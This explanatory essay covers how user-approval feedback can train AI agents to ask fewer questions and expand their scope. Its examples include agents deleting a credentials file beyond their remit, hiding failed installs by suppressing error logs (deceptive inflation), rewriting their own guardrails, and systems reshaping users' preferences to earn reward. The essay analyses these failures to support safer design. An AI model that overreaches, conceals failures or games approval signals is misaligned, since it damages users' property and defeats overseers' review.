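# Learning from User Approval and Gradual Scope Expansion in AI Agents

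## How agents learn from the people who use them

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions as well as answer questions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its models, defines an agent by its tools, which let it run code, call outside services or send messages. In most current agents, a large language model writes text, and ordinary software carries out the commands in that text. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool use in Anthropic's sample, so much of what people know about agents in practice comes from coding.

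Companies increasingly change AI agents in response to their users. A user presses a thumbs-up button, keeps an agent's edit, grants a permission or complains, and the company uses that reaction to develop the next version. Deployment feedback is any signal from real users that is used to change a released system. The concern is that users tend to reward agents that proceed with the work, so repeated updates would favour agents that take more initiative and ask less, even when they should ask. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and updates could also produce agents that ask too much.

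### Policies, rewards and paid raters

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a score called a reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains it with a thermostat. The thermostat reads the temperature of a room, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of switching the heater on at each temperature. The designers choose only the reward, and the policy starts out random. Over many trials, the training algorithm makes the choices that led to reward more probable, until the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

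An agent responds to the conversation so far and the results from its tools, as a thermostat responds to temperature. Its possible actions are messages and commands, including questions to the user. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), a study of when agents should interrupt people, describes a policy that chooses at each step whether to ask the user, call a tool or respond. An agent therefore has some probability of asking, just as the thermostat has some probability of turning on the heat, and training can change that probability without anyone intending it.

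A thermometer settles whether the thermostat did well. Nothing comparable exists for most of what people want from a language model, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fills the gap with human judgement. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the classic recipe at OpenAI. They hired 40 contractors on the strength of a screening test. The contractors wrote sample answers, which the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate. They then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the contractors would prefer. Reinforcement learning then pushed the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

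E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, r is the reward model's score and E is the average over many prompts and answers. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model π₀, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. Optimizing its score hard enough leads to reward hacking, where the policy scores high on the training signal in a way its designers did not want. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

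### Replacing the raters with users

Han, Chen and colleagues draw on Meta's experience in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) to argue that trained annotators may not share everyday users' priorities. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, goes further in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), calling users the most faithful judges available because the intention behind a request is theirs.

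There is decent evidence that users know things the model does not. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise faulty answers from real conversations, with and without seeing the user's complaint. The larger model fixed 89% of the problems with the complaint and 70% without it, and the smaller one fixed 53% and 26%. Another model graded the results, but it agreed only weakly with human graders on these conversations. It agreed well with them on a second set of answers, in which the researchers had planted the errors, and the complaints helped there too. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had earlier found, in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, that using the content of users' feedback improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

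So the signal is worth having. It also differs from a contractor's ranking in several ways that bear on whether an agent keeps asking.

An approval signal is deployment feedback that a developer reads as "the user was satisfied". It can be explicit or inferred. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added a reward based on explicit thumbs-up ratings. But users rarely say that they are satisfied. About 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot received the heart emoji that Han and colleagues used as their signal. The Qwen Team had a model label 535,737 exchanges between software engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the engineers' reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Because praise is rare, developers also infer approval from behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson,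 Trapani and colleagues at the coding company Cursor, describes tracking whether an agent's edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. *Echo*, by Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes a system at Tencent that waits until a programmer has moved on, then trains the model to produce whatever code is now in the gap the model was meant to fill.

Developers who infer approval from users' behaviour must decide how to treat silence. If they count it as approval, they also count mistakes that nobody noticed as successes. The Qwen Team counts it as implicit approval when a user accepts a result and goes straight to a new requirement, though it instructed its labelling model to mark doubtful cases neutral. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models every night on the day's work and built one version of the feedback reader to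 discard silence and moving on as uninformative.

Jackson and colleagues receive a user's reaction to most suggested edits within an hour. Such quick feedback is convenient for training, but it comes too early to reflect any harm that takes a week to appear. The researchers expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because the user will judge a finished outcome.

User feedback is also limited by what the user can see. A contractor compares several answers side by side, but a user sees only what the agent did and never learns how the session would have gone if it had asked first. Users are also polite, and may thank an agent that has failed. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, simulated customers could see the conversation but not the database in which the agent was working. A separate model interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for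 training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes marked down valid refusals, because people seldom send a heart to a system that has just declined to help. Questions may be marked down for the same reason, since they also leave the user without the thing requested. Much feedback is also personal, so one user's impatience with questions is a poor guide to what another user wants. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter feedback, it classified only 47.9% of cases as useful for everyone asking the same question.

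The last difference is that users respond to what the system did earlier, so its behavior affects the data it later learns from. In standard RLHF, as Lambert points out, prompts come from a fixed collection and the model's answer has no influence on the next prompt. Online learning means repeatedly updating a system on data that its current version produces in use. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes this loop, in which the improved model goes back into service and collects the data for the next round. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used fixed conversation logs for its experiments and named a continually updating model as the next step. Cursor already runs such a model, with a cycle of about five hours.

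If the developer uses the currently deployed version as π₀ in each round, the KL penalty limits how far the agent can move in that round but not the total change over many rounds. Once an agent has almost stopped asking, it produces almost no sessions in which it asked, so later updates have little data from which to relearn the habit.

### One request, from the prompt to the update

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user casually asks an agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are project files, a readme and some notes, and two are rubbish. The fifth, .env.old, looks like rubbish but holds the only copy of the address and access key for a live database. A cautious agent deletes the two rubbish files and asks about the rest. In the paper's illustration with four agent products, three also deleted the credentials.

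Their test ends at the deletion. Suppose that both sorts of agent are in service and that the developer trains on users' reactions.

The cautious agent reports two deletions and asks whether it can also delete .env.old. The user, busy in another window, sees the question twenty minutes later and replies "no, keep that one". The log shows a completed task with a delay, an extra exchange and a message that begins with "no". The user gave no thumbs-up, and an automatic labeller could easily label the exchange as neutral, or even as a complaint.

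The other agent deletes all three files and reports that the folder is tidy. The user glances at the folder, sees the readme and the notes, and presses thumbs-up, which is an explicit approval signal. If the user instead moves on without pressing anything, the developer's software infers approval because nobody restored a file. This measure can't distinguish a deletion the user didn't notice from one the user wanted. Someone notices the missing key at the next release, perhaps weeks after the session went into a training set.

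The training update makes the higher-scoring behaviour, deleting old-looking files and then reporting it, more likely in similar situations. Asking first becomes no more likely, and may become less likely. A single session hardly changes a model, but many thousands that favour the same behaviour can change it noticeably.

Whether training discourages the deletion depends on whether the user checks the folder. If the user looks properly, sees that .env.old is gone, recovers it from a backup and complains, the same deletion produces a negative signal, and training would discourage the behaviour. The signal would probably be unmistakable, since in the Qwen Team's data the labelling model was highly confident of 81.8% of the negative reactions and only 18.7% of the neutral ones.

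### Wanted initiative, overreach and two meanings of "checking"

Agents ask some questions that users would rather not answer, such as what to do with a temporary file when the user has asked for a tidy folder. *Ask Less, Ask Better* expresses the trade-off between reward and attention as U = R − λA, where R is the reward for the task, A is the amount of the user's attention the agent takes up, and λ is how much reward the user would give up to save one unit of attention. The right number of questions differs between users because λ does, and the agent does not know a user's λ in advance.

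Deleting the credentials is different. An agent's scope is the set of actions the user has authorised, explicitly or by clear implication, and overreach is an action outside that scope during a legitimate task. Qu and colleagues define overreach slightly more narrowly, as an action that the prompt does not authorise and that either changes something or reads from a place marked as sensitive, such as a folder of access keys. Scope expansion is an increase, over successive versions or sessions, in what an agent does without being asked or authorised. Counting an agent's questions cannot detect scope expansion, because the count falls by one whether the agent drops a pointless question or a necessary one.

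"Reduced checking" is also ambiguous because it can mean fewer check-ins or less review. A check-in is when the agent pauses to ask a question or request permission, and review is when the user inspects what the agent proposes or has done. Anthropic's study separately counted the times its coding agent stopped on its own and users' approvals and interruptions. Either check-ins or review can fall while the other holds steady, since an agent may stop asking while its user still reads every line, or keep asking a user who clicks "yes" without reading.

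### Three ways for an agent to do more

As in the folder example, training can change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The change then reaches everyone who uses the new version.

An agent can also rewrite the files that steer it. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studies self-updating agents, which reflect on feedback and then revise their standing instructions, memory or reusable tools while their weights stay fixed. If a user once tells such an agent that it need not ask about temporary files, it might write itself the rule "delete old files without asking", which covers far more than the user said. Das and colleagues use the term "guardrail erosion" for changes that weaken the authorisation or confirmation an agent requires before it acts.

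In other cases the agent learns nothing, and a person or a product gives it wider permissions. Users are more likely to turn on automatic approval as they gain experience. Companies also redesign their products. Cursor, for example, has a mode in which a classifier screens the actions that need judgement, and only about 7% of chats in that mode interrupt the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers can deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has at a given level of capability. That choice has a large effect on how often agents overreach. When Qu and colleagues ran one model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, inside several agent products, it overreached in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product. The rates were lowest in the product that asks before continuing.

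An agent that asked before deleting last month may delete without asking this month because its weights changed, because it wrote itself new instructions, or because someone changed its permissions. These changes look the same to the user, but only the first two count as learning by the agent. A study that reports growing autonomy without holding permissions fixed may have measured changes in permissions rather than learning.

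### The hypothesis in four links

The worry about learning from approval is a chain of four claims:

1. Users approve more when the agent acts without asking than when it stops to ask.
2. Updates act on that difference, so that later versions ask less.
3. As the agent comes to seem reliable, users review its work less.
4. With less review, users reject fewer overreaching actions, and the next round of updates penalises overreach more weakly.

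Whether user feedback teaches an agent to overreach depends on the catch rate, the share of overreaching actions that a reviewer notices and rejects. In the folder example, the user who complained caught the overreach, and the user who pressed thumbs-up did not. An agent can learn to overreach even if nobody wants it to and its only aim is a good score.

Any of the four claims could be false in a given product. A reward can favour asking questions. Jackson and colleagues report a period in which their model learned to put off risky edits by asking, because it was not penalized for code it never wrote. A developer can reduce the influence of users' approval by adding other rewards, as Han and colleagues did when they trained on separate rewards for helpfulness and safety alongside the hearts. Experienced users might watch for trouble instead of approving each step, without reviewing any less.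 Overreach can also be discovered without a reviewer, when a test fails or a program cannot find its key, although the complaint then has to reach the training data and be matched to the right session. No known study tests all four claims in one deployed agent, so the evidence for each has to come from a different source.

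## When approval rewards acting without asking: a formal model

The claims about approval, updates and rejected overreach all concern rewards, and simple algebra shows when they are consistent with one another. The ask-or-act model below illustrates the direction of each quantity's effect. Its parameters are invented, so its percentages are not forecasts.

### Asking against acting

An agent is about to take an action during a task, such as deleting an old-looking file. The action is overreach with probability p. The agent can act at once, or ask the user first and act only if they agree.

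If the agent acts at once, it normally earns a reward of 1. When the action was overreach, the user later notices with probability d, and the reward is −L instead. Overreach that the user never notices still earns 1. Each noticed overreach therefore costs 1 + L, and on average

reward for acting = 1 − (1 + L)·p·d

A check-in costs c, which stands for the user's time and patience. If the action is overreach, the user spots it with probability q and refuses. The agent then leaves that action out, finishes the rest of the task and still earns 1, less c. If the user misses the overreach and says yes, the agent goes ahead and the user may still discover the damage later:

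reward for asking = 1 − c − (1 + L)·p·(1 − q)·d

Subtracting one from the other, asking earns more only when

(1 + L)·p·q·d > c

The left side is the average penalty that asking avoids. Asking avoids a penalty only if the action was overreach, the user would spot it when asked, and the user would otherwise have found out later. The three probabilities multiply, so asking is unlikely to be worthwhile if any one of them is small.

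Suppose p = 0.05, L = 5, c = 0.1 and d = 0.5. If the user spots every overreach (q = 1), asking saves 6 × 0.05 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is more than c, so the agent does better by asking. If the user spots only 17% of overreaches (q = 0.17), asking saves 0.0255, which is well below c, so the agent does better by acting without asking. The two options break even at q = 2/3.

*CAPTURE* (2026), a study of agents that adapt to individual users, includes a similar condition, under which the agent should ask when its expected error exceeds the penalty for asking plus the chance of a wrong answer. The proof assumes that wrong answers are equally likely in both directions. A user who clicks "yes" out of habit violates that assumption, because nearly all of their errors are approvals.

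The ask-or-act model favours asking in one respect, because the agent loses only c when the user refuses. If a labeller instead scores a refusal as neutral, as in the folder example, the refusal earns 0 instead of 1, and the saving with an attentive user drops from 0.15 to 0.10, which only equals c. If the developer's software scores a refusal as badly as a complaint about real damage, the agent never gains by asking, however attentive the user is.

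### From a small difference to a habit

Suppose the agent currently acts without asking 20% of the time, and each update adds the difference in reward to the log-odds of acting. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of acting divided by the probability of asking, so 20% corresponds to −1.386. With the careless user, acting earns 0.0745 more than asking. The first update raises the probability of acting only from 20% to 21.2%, but forty updates add 2.98 to the log-odds and raise the probability to about 83%. With the attentive user, acting earns 0.05 less than asking, and forty updates lower the probability to about 3%.

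This rule matches natural policy gradient, a known training method that *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) analyses. Each update multiplies an action's probability by the exponential of the step size times its expected return, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. With two options, this adds the difference in their expected returns, times the step size, to the log-odds. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) explains that in ordinary policy gradient, the step for a chosen action shrinks as that action becomes more probable. With the same step size, the careless case would take roughly a hundred updates to reach 83% under ordinary policy gradient.

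The KL-penalized objective given earlier leads to the same rule. For two options, its exact solution shifts the log-odds by the difference in reward divided by β. If β is 1 and the developer uses the newly deployed version as π₀ in every round, the shifts accumulate and the agent again reaches 83% after forty rounds. If the developer keeps the original version as π₀, the shift happens only once and the agent stays at 21.2% however many rounds follow. But a fixed π₀ gives little protection when the penalty is weak. With β at 0.025, the agent could reach 83% in a single round.

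The update depends only on which behaviour earned more reward, so the agent doesn't need to want autonomy, or anything else. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects the same rule to evolutionary game theory, where a strategy spreads through a population if it earns more than average. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies the idea to whatever patterns inside an AI system cause its behaviour. Reward strengthens the patterns that led to it, which can be as simple as a tendency to treat old-looking files as rubbish.

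The essay also gives reasons why selection may fall short. Training cannot strengthen a behaviour that never occurs during training, so if an agent always asks before deleting anything, training cannot reward it for deleting without asking. Developers also test new versions before release and may reject or retrain one that has become reckless. This second round of selection can work against the first.

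### When approvals wear down review

So far q has stayed fixed. There is some reason to expect it to fall, since *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers approved 27.9% of AI agents' code submissions early in their experience and 42.4% later.

Let q start at 1 and fall by 0.02 with each round of approvals, down to a floor of 0.17. For the first 17 rounds q is above two thirds, so the updates make asking more likely, and the share of actions taken without asking drops from 20% to 14%. Once q falls below two thirds, the share rises again, to about 20% after 34 rounds, 26% after 40 and 87% after 80. A developer who evaluated the agent in round 17 would have found it more cautious than at the start, and nothing in its behaviour would have indicated that the trend was about to reverse.

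The threshold, c / ((1 + L)·p·d), rises when the agent proposes fewer overreaching actions. If p falls from 0.05 to 0.03, the threshold exceeds 1, and asking earns less reward than acting without asking, even with a perfect reviewer. The threshold also rises if users who trust the agent stop looking at its finished work, because that lowers d.

Where the loop ends depends heavily on why q falls. One possible reason is fatigue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose reliability declines once the number of reviews exceeds a limit. With a limit of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of an agent's proposed actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When every action was sent, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, so the simulation shows the effects of fatigue but not how fast real people tire.

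This fatigue limits the loop because users recover when the agent asks them fewer questions. Suppose q depends only on how often the agent asks, falling linearly from 1 when it hardly ever asks to 0.17 when it always does. The updates then settle where q is two thirds and the agent asks about 40% of the time.

If q falls instead because the user has come to trust the agent after a long run of good results, asking fewer questions does not restore it, and the share of actions taken without asking keeps rising. The early data might look much the same in both cases.

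### Refusals that never reach the log

The rewards above are averages over everything that happens. A developer sees only what the logs contain, and the agent's own behaviour affects that.

Learning theorists call a related problem apple tasting, in which the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by eating it (*Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, 2026). Economists and statisticians meet the problem in lending, where a bank observes repayment or default only if it makes the loan (*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, 2020). Asking the user plays the same role for an agent. If the agent never asks about an action, it gets no refusal to learn from.

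Consider 1,000 proposed actions, of which 50 are overreach. An agent that always asks an attentive user gets 50 refusals, each tied to a specific unwanted action. An agent that never asks gets no refusals, only complaints about the overreach that the user later notices. If the user notices 25 of the 50 and complains, the other 25 are logged as successes. A developer working from that log would estimate the rate of overreach at 2.5%, half the true rate. The bank at least leaves missing repayment records blank, whereas a developer who treats silence as approval records each missing response as a 1.

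Repeated updates widen the gap. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this kind of loop, in which the deployed model affects both the cases that arise and the outcomes anyone observes, and it calls training on the accepted cases alone the naive solution. In the ask-or-act model, an agent that acts without asking 20% of the time and has an attentive user gets 40 refusals per 1,000 actions. Once it acts without asking 83% of the time and the user has become careless, it gets one or two. A developer who measured overreach by refusals would see a large improvement, even though the agent's proposals are as bad as before.

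### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an older theoretical argument that a well-designed agent should welcome a check. It analyses a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act, which gives the person a benefit U that may be negative; switch itself off, which gives 0; or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

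A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. By waiting, the robot therefore keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, the gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative.

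Let U be 1 with probability 0.95 and −5 with probability 0.05. Acting yields 0.70 on average, and waiting for a rational person's decision yields 0.95, so waiting gains 0.25. If the person instead allows every good action but stops only 17% of the bad ones, the gain shrinks to 0.0425. If the person approves everything, the gain is zero.

The failed assumption is that the person's answer depends on what the action is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that when the answer is random and unrelated to U, the extreme case, waiting is never better than the robot's best alternative. They also studied a "noisily rational" person, who errs mostly when little is at stake. Even that person stops a harmful action more than half the time, so someone who stops only 17% of harmful actions is worse than their analysis allows for. They give the example of a toddler alone in a self-driving car, where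 an off switch would be a bad idea because the child's judgement should carry little weight.

Carelessness alone still leaves a small gain from waiting, and the game has no penalty for waiting. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on the framework behind the game, adds a penalty and argues that the best agent would then sometimes act on an uncertain plan without asking. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, the gain of 0.25 still justifies waiting, but the gain of 0.0425 does not.

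The payoffs also differ. The robot in the game does well only if the person benefits, whether or not the person learns what happened. An agent trained on approval gets its full reward when nobody notices its overreach, which halves the value of asking when d is 0.5.

Even a careful user may not be the right one to decide if the agent knows something the user doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) gives an example about deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the old or the new type. Old code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. New code is worth −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the machine, and 5 on version 2.0. If the assistant always asks, the user's best rule is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average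 of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. Acting without asking is therefore sometimes right even when both sides want the same thing and the user makes no mistakes. If the assistant can tell the user everything it has seen, the user can safely make every decision, so the value of asking depends partly on how much the assistant explains.

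*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a less benign version. A warehouse robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way. The supervisor can't see this. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the robot's plan is hazardous, so she expects a small net benefit from going ahead and would approve if asked. Because asking carries a penalty and wouldn't change her decision, the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls. The failure disappears if the supervisor treats being asked as a warning. That works only if the robot asks rarely enough for a question to indicate danger, which is another reason for an agent not to ask about everything.

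These games examine what an agent should do given its beliefs. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) instead examines behaviour learned through training. An agent chooses between acting and asking while a simulated human chooses between trusting and overseeing. Both receive the same reward, with a large penalty for any unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid where patches of lava had appeared since its original training. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 for asking. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, while the share of steps on which the agent asked fell from about half to 28.2%.

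So training can reduce questions and make an agent safer, but the shared reward penalised every violation, including any the human missed, which corresponds to d = 1. Overman and Bayati proved that an agent that shares the human's reward cannot gain by acting without asking when doing so leaves the human worse off. They also showed that small differences between the two rewards do limited damage. Approval creates a large difference, since an unnoticed overreach gives the agent a reward of 1 and might leave the user worse off by 5.

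### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), by Lang, Foote and colleagues, examines that difference. They assumed that a person sees only some observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and judges that, whereas ordinary RLHF treats the person as judging what the system actually did. Training then maximises how good the work looks to the person (G_obs) instead of its true value (G).

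In the main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, software for running calculations on a graphics card. It can skip the second step, attempt it normally, or attempt it with a command that suppresses error messages. The person sees only the log. A failed normal attempt leaves an error in the log, but a failed attempt with errors suppressed leaves nothing, so the person has to guess whether the agent skipped the step or hid a failure. If the person thinks hiding is unlikely, the empty log looks better than one with an error, and training favours suppressing errors.

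Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if, compared with the truly best policy, it both looks better and leads the person to overestimate it more. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices real value to stop the person from underestimating it. In their example, a package installs silently when all goes well, so a sceptical person suspects that the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to produce a long log that the person would prefer not to read. They proved that a policy that looks best must show at least one of the two failures if what the person sees is fully determined by what happened and the truly best policy doesn't also look best.

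The ask-or-act model can produce deceptive inflation without hidden error messages. The table compares the agent's reward with the real value of its work, which counts every executed overreach as −5 whether or not the user notices.

| Share of overreach the user spots when asked | Reward for asking | Reward for acting | Real value of asking | Real value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
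| 50% | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 17% | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

At 50%, the user is better off when the agent asks, but the agent earns more by acting. Training on approval would therefore remove questions worth asking. At 17%, acting is better for both, because asking prevents too little damage to justify the interruption. But if the damage from an overreach exceeds about 11, as it might with the loss of the only copy of a database key, even the careless user would be better off being asked.

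A developer who knew exactly how people interpret what they see could correct for part of this. When Lang and colleagues built the person's beliefs into the training in four small tests, the agent found the truly best policy in three, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. But some information never reaches the feedback. A successful installation looks the same whether or not errors were suppressed, so no number of comparisons can reveal how much the person would mind the suppression.

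### Too many questions, and other ways the model could be wrong

The same inequality can also lead an agent to ask too often. If c is zero, asking is never worse than acting without asking, and it is better whenever there is any chance that the user would catch and later penalise an overreach. The agent should then ask before every action. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes such an assistant, a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug, as practically useless.

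By asking, an agent can also shift the blame to the user. Suppose that a user who has said yes never complains about the result, or that the developer's software doesn't count such complaints against the agent. Then q drops out of the condition, and asking earns more reward than acting without asking whenever (1 + L)·p·d exceeds c. With the original numbers, (1 + L)·p·d is 0.15 and c is 0.1, so the agent would question the careless user as readily as the attentive one. This seems to have happened during the period when Cursor's Composer put off risky edits by asking.

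Experiments that change the reward for questions broadly agree with the formal model. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trained a model with separate rewards for asking at the right times and for asking useful questions. Without the first reward, the model asked about far fewer ambiguous queries. With neither reward, it asked about 8.7% of ambiguous queries and 3.5% of clear ones. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trained a model with a range of penalties for asking and got a better result. On one dataset, the model asked too often before training. Afterwards it answered directly more often but still asked more about ambiguous queries than about clear ones.

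The prediction that agents drift towards acting could fail for several reasons. Users may punish surprises much more heavily than L = 5. With the careless user, asking earns more reward than acting once L exceeds about 22.5, so a few furious complaints could outweigh many mild approvals if the reward reflected how angry users were. Failing tests and programs can raise d. Some users may like being asked, which makes c negative.

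A fixed c also leaves out what the agent does while it waits for an answer and whether other agents need answers from the same person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled agents that can continue with other parts of a task after sending a question, and found that having other work to do can make it better to ask sooner. In their model several agents share one person, so one agent's question can delay the answers that others need.

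The model's biggest simplification is probably its single value of p. The agent should keep asking before it deletes files like .env.old if half of those deletions are overreach, since a question then saves 0.255 even with the careless user. It should stop asking about temporary files if only one in a thousand matters, because even with a perfect reviewer a question would save just 0.003. An agent that learned both lessons would ask less often overall but still ask about files like .env.old. It is uncertain whether training can keep the two lessons separate, because the same weights handle both kinds of file, and a lower rate of asking learned on temporary files could carry over to credentials.

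## Recommender systems and drifting preferences

The ask-or-act model treats c, the burden on the user of answering a question, as fixed. In practice, c might rise because someone who has worked for months with an agent that rarely asks may find questions more annoying. If c rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the agent would do better by acting without asking, even with an attentive user. The agent's own behaviour would then have changed the preference it learns from.

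Researchers have studied this possibility longest in recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products people see. A recommender learns from clicks and viewing time, and what it shows can change what people click on later. The evidence mainly concerns the second link of the hypothesis, that updates act on differences in users' reactions. It also concerns whether users' preferences stay the same between updates, which none of the four links covers.

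### How the loop works

A recommender scores every available item and shows the user those with the highest scores. The user may click on some of them. The developer adds the clicks to the training data and retrains the system, and the new version chooses what the user sees next. Users can't click on items the system never shows them, so if the developer keeps only the clicks, the data doesn't distinguish items nobody wanted from items nobody saw.

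The loop can distort what people consume even if their tastes never change. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) demonstrated this in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, using simulated communities of 100 users. Ten new items arrived at each step, and each item had a fixed value to each user. Users knew their own tastes well but also favoured items near the top of the list. An item in tenth place carried about 16% of the weight it would have had in first place, so a user might choose the top item instead, even if they liked it only a fifth as much.

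The researchers compared four common methods, which recommended items by overall popularity, by their attributes, by what the user's friends chose, or by patterns in everyone's choices. They also tested a random recommender and an ideal one that knew every item's true value. To measure how alike users had become, they paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had consumed by the number either had consumed. When a system trained only once, this overlap rose a little above its level under ideal recommendations and then fell back. When a system retrained at every step, the overlap kept growing without a corresponding increase in value to users. Users whose choices had converged most with their neighbours' tended to do worst.

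Chaney and colleagues also warned that testing on logged data favours systems similar to the one that produced the log. The same problem could affect agents. If an agent seldom asked questions, its records contain few cases in which a question prevented damage, so a new version that asks more has little chance of scoring well on those records.

Users' tastes can also change. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) analysed this in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. In their model, a click raises the user's interest in an item by a small step, and seeing the item without clicking lowers it by the same amount. The probability of a click rises with interest. If the step is 0.01 and interest stands at 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, so each showing adds about 0.005 on average. At −1, each showing subtracts about 0.005 on average. Interest therefore tends to drift away from zero.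 Jiang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, it eventually moves arbitrarily far from its starting point if the system keeps showing the item.

Since the model assumes this drift, the simulations could show only which recommenders speed it up. Each system had 100 items and showed five at a time for 5,000 steps. A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly caused faster drift than two standard algorithms that had to discover them, and random recommendations caused the slowest drift. The recommender that picked the items whose appeal grew most quickly with exposure caused the fastest drift and also got the most clicks in the long run. The best remedies were to keep showing some items at random and to keep adding new ones, so that no single item appeared indefinitely.

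### Systems that gain by changing their users

A recommender that maximizes long-run clicks can gain by shaping its users' tastes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that rewarding a recommender only for the next click can fail to prevent this, even though any extra clicks from changing a user's tastes would come too late to be rewarded.

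Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future inputs. A news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions, but also by driving away unpredictable users or changing the remaining users' interests so that they become easier to predict. An incentive to cause such a shift is "hidden" if the learning algorithm would not find the behaviour however long it trained, and "revealed" if it would.

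In one test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating costs 0.5 now and adds 1 to the reward on the next step. A learner that always defects earns −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. But the training rule counts only the current step, so it favours defecting, and learners trained in the ordinary way almost always ended up defecting. This is the intended result, because cooperation in this game represents giving up some current reward to change later conditions.

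The researchers then kept the reward the same but added an outer loop called population-based training. It runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, judged by their reward on the latest step. A learner that cooperates on that step usually cooperated on the previous one too, so it earns 0, while a habitual defector earns −0.5. The outer loop therefore copies the cooperator. The inner training rule still pushes each learner towards defecting, but with large populations and frequent copying, the outer loop's selection often outweighed that push.

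Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed the test in three of five runs even without an outer loop, cooperating 80–90% of the time in those runs. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it credited the current move with a benefit that the previous move had caused.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing a type of article raised a user's interest in it, and users became less likely to return if the top article didn't interest them. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users also changed faster. The extra shift appeared only once accuracy passed about 60%, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly accurate before selection can exploit its users. The researchers tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so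 that a different learner benefited from any change. This mostly solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work in the news recommender.

Companies also run outer loops when they use A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and keep the version with the better results. If the test lasts long enough for a version to change its users, that version can win by making them easier to please. Suppose a company tests two versions of a coding agent, each trained only on reactions to its latest edit. After a month, users of the version that never asks may have stopped reading its edits closely, and so complain less. The company would keep that version, even though neither version's training reward depended on users' reactions a month later.

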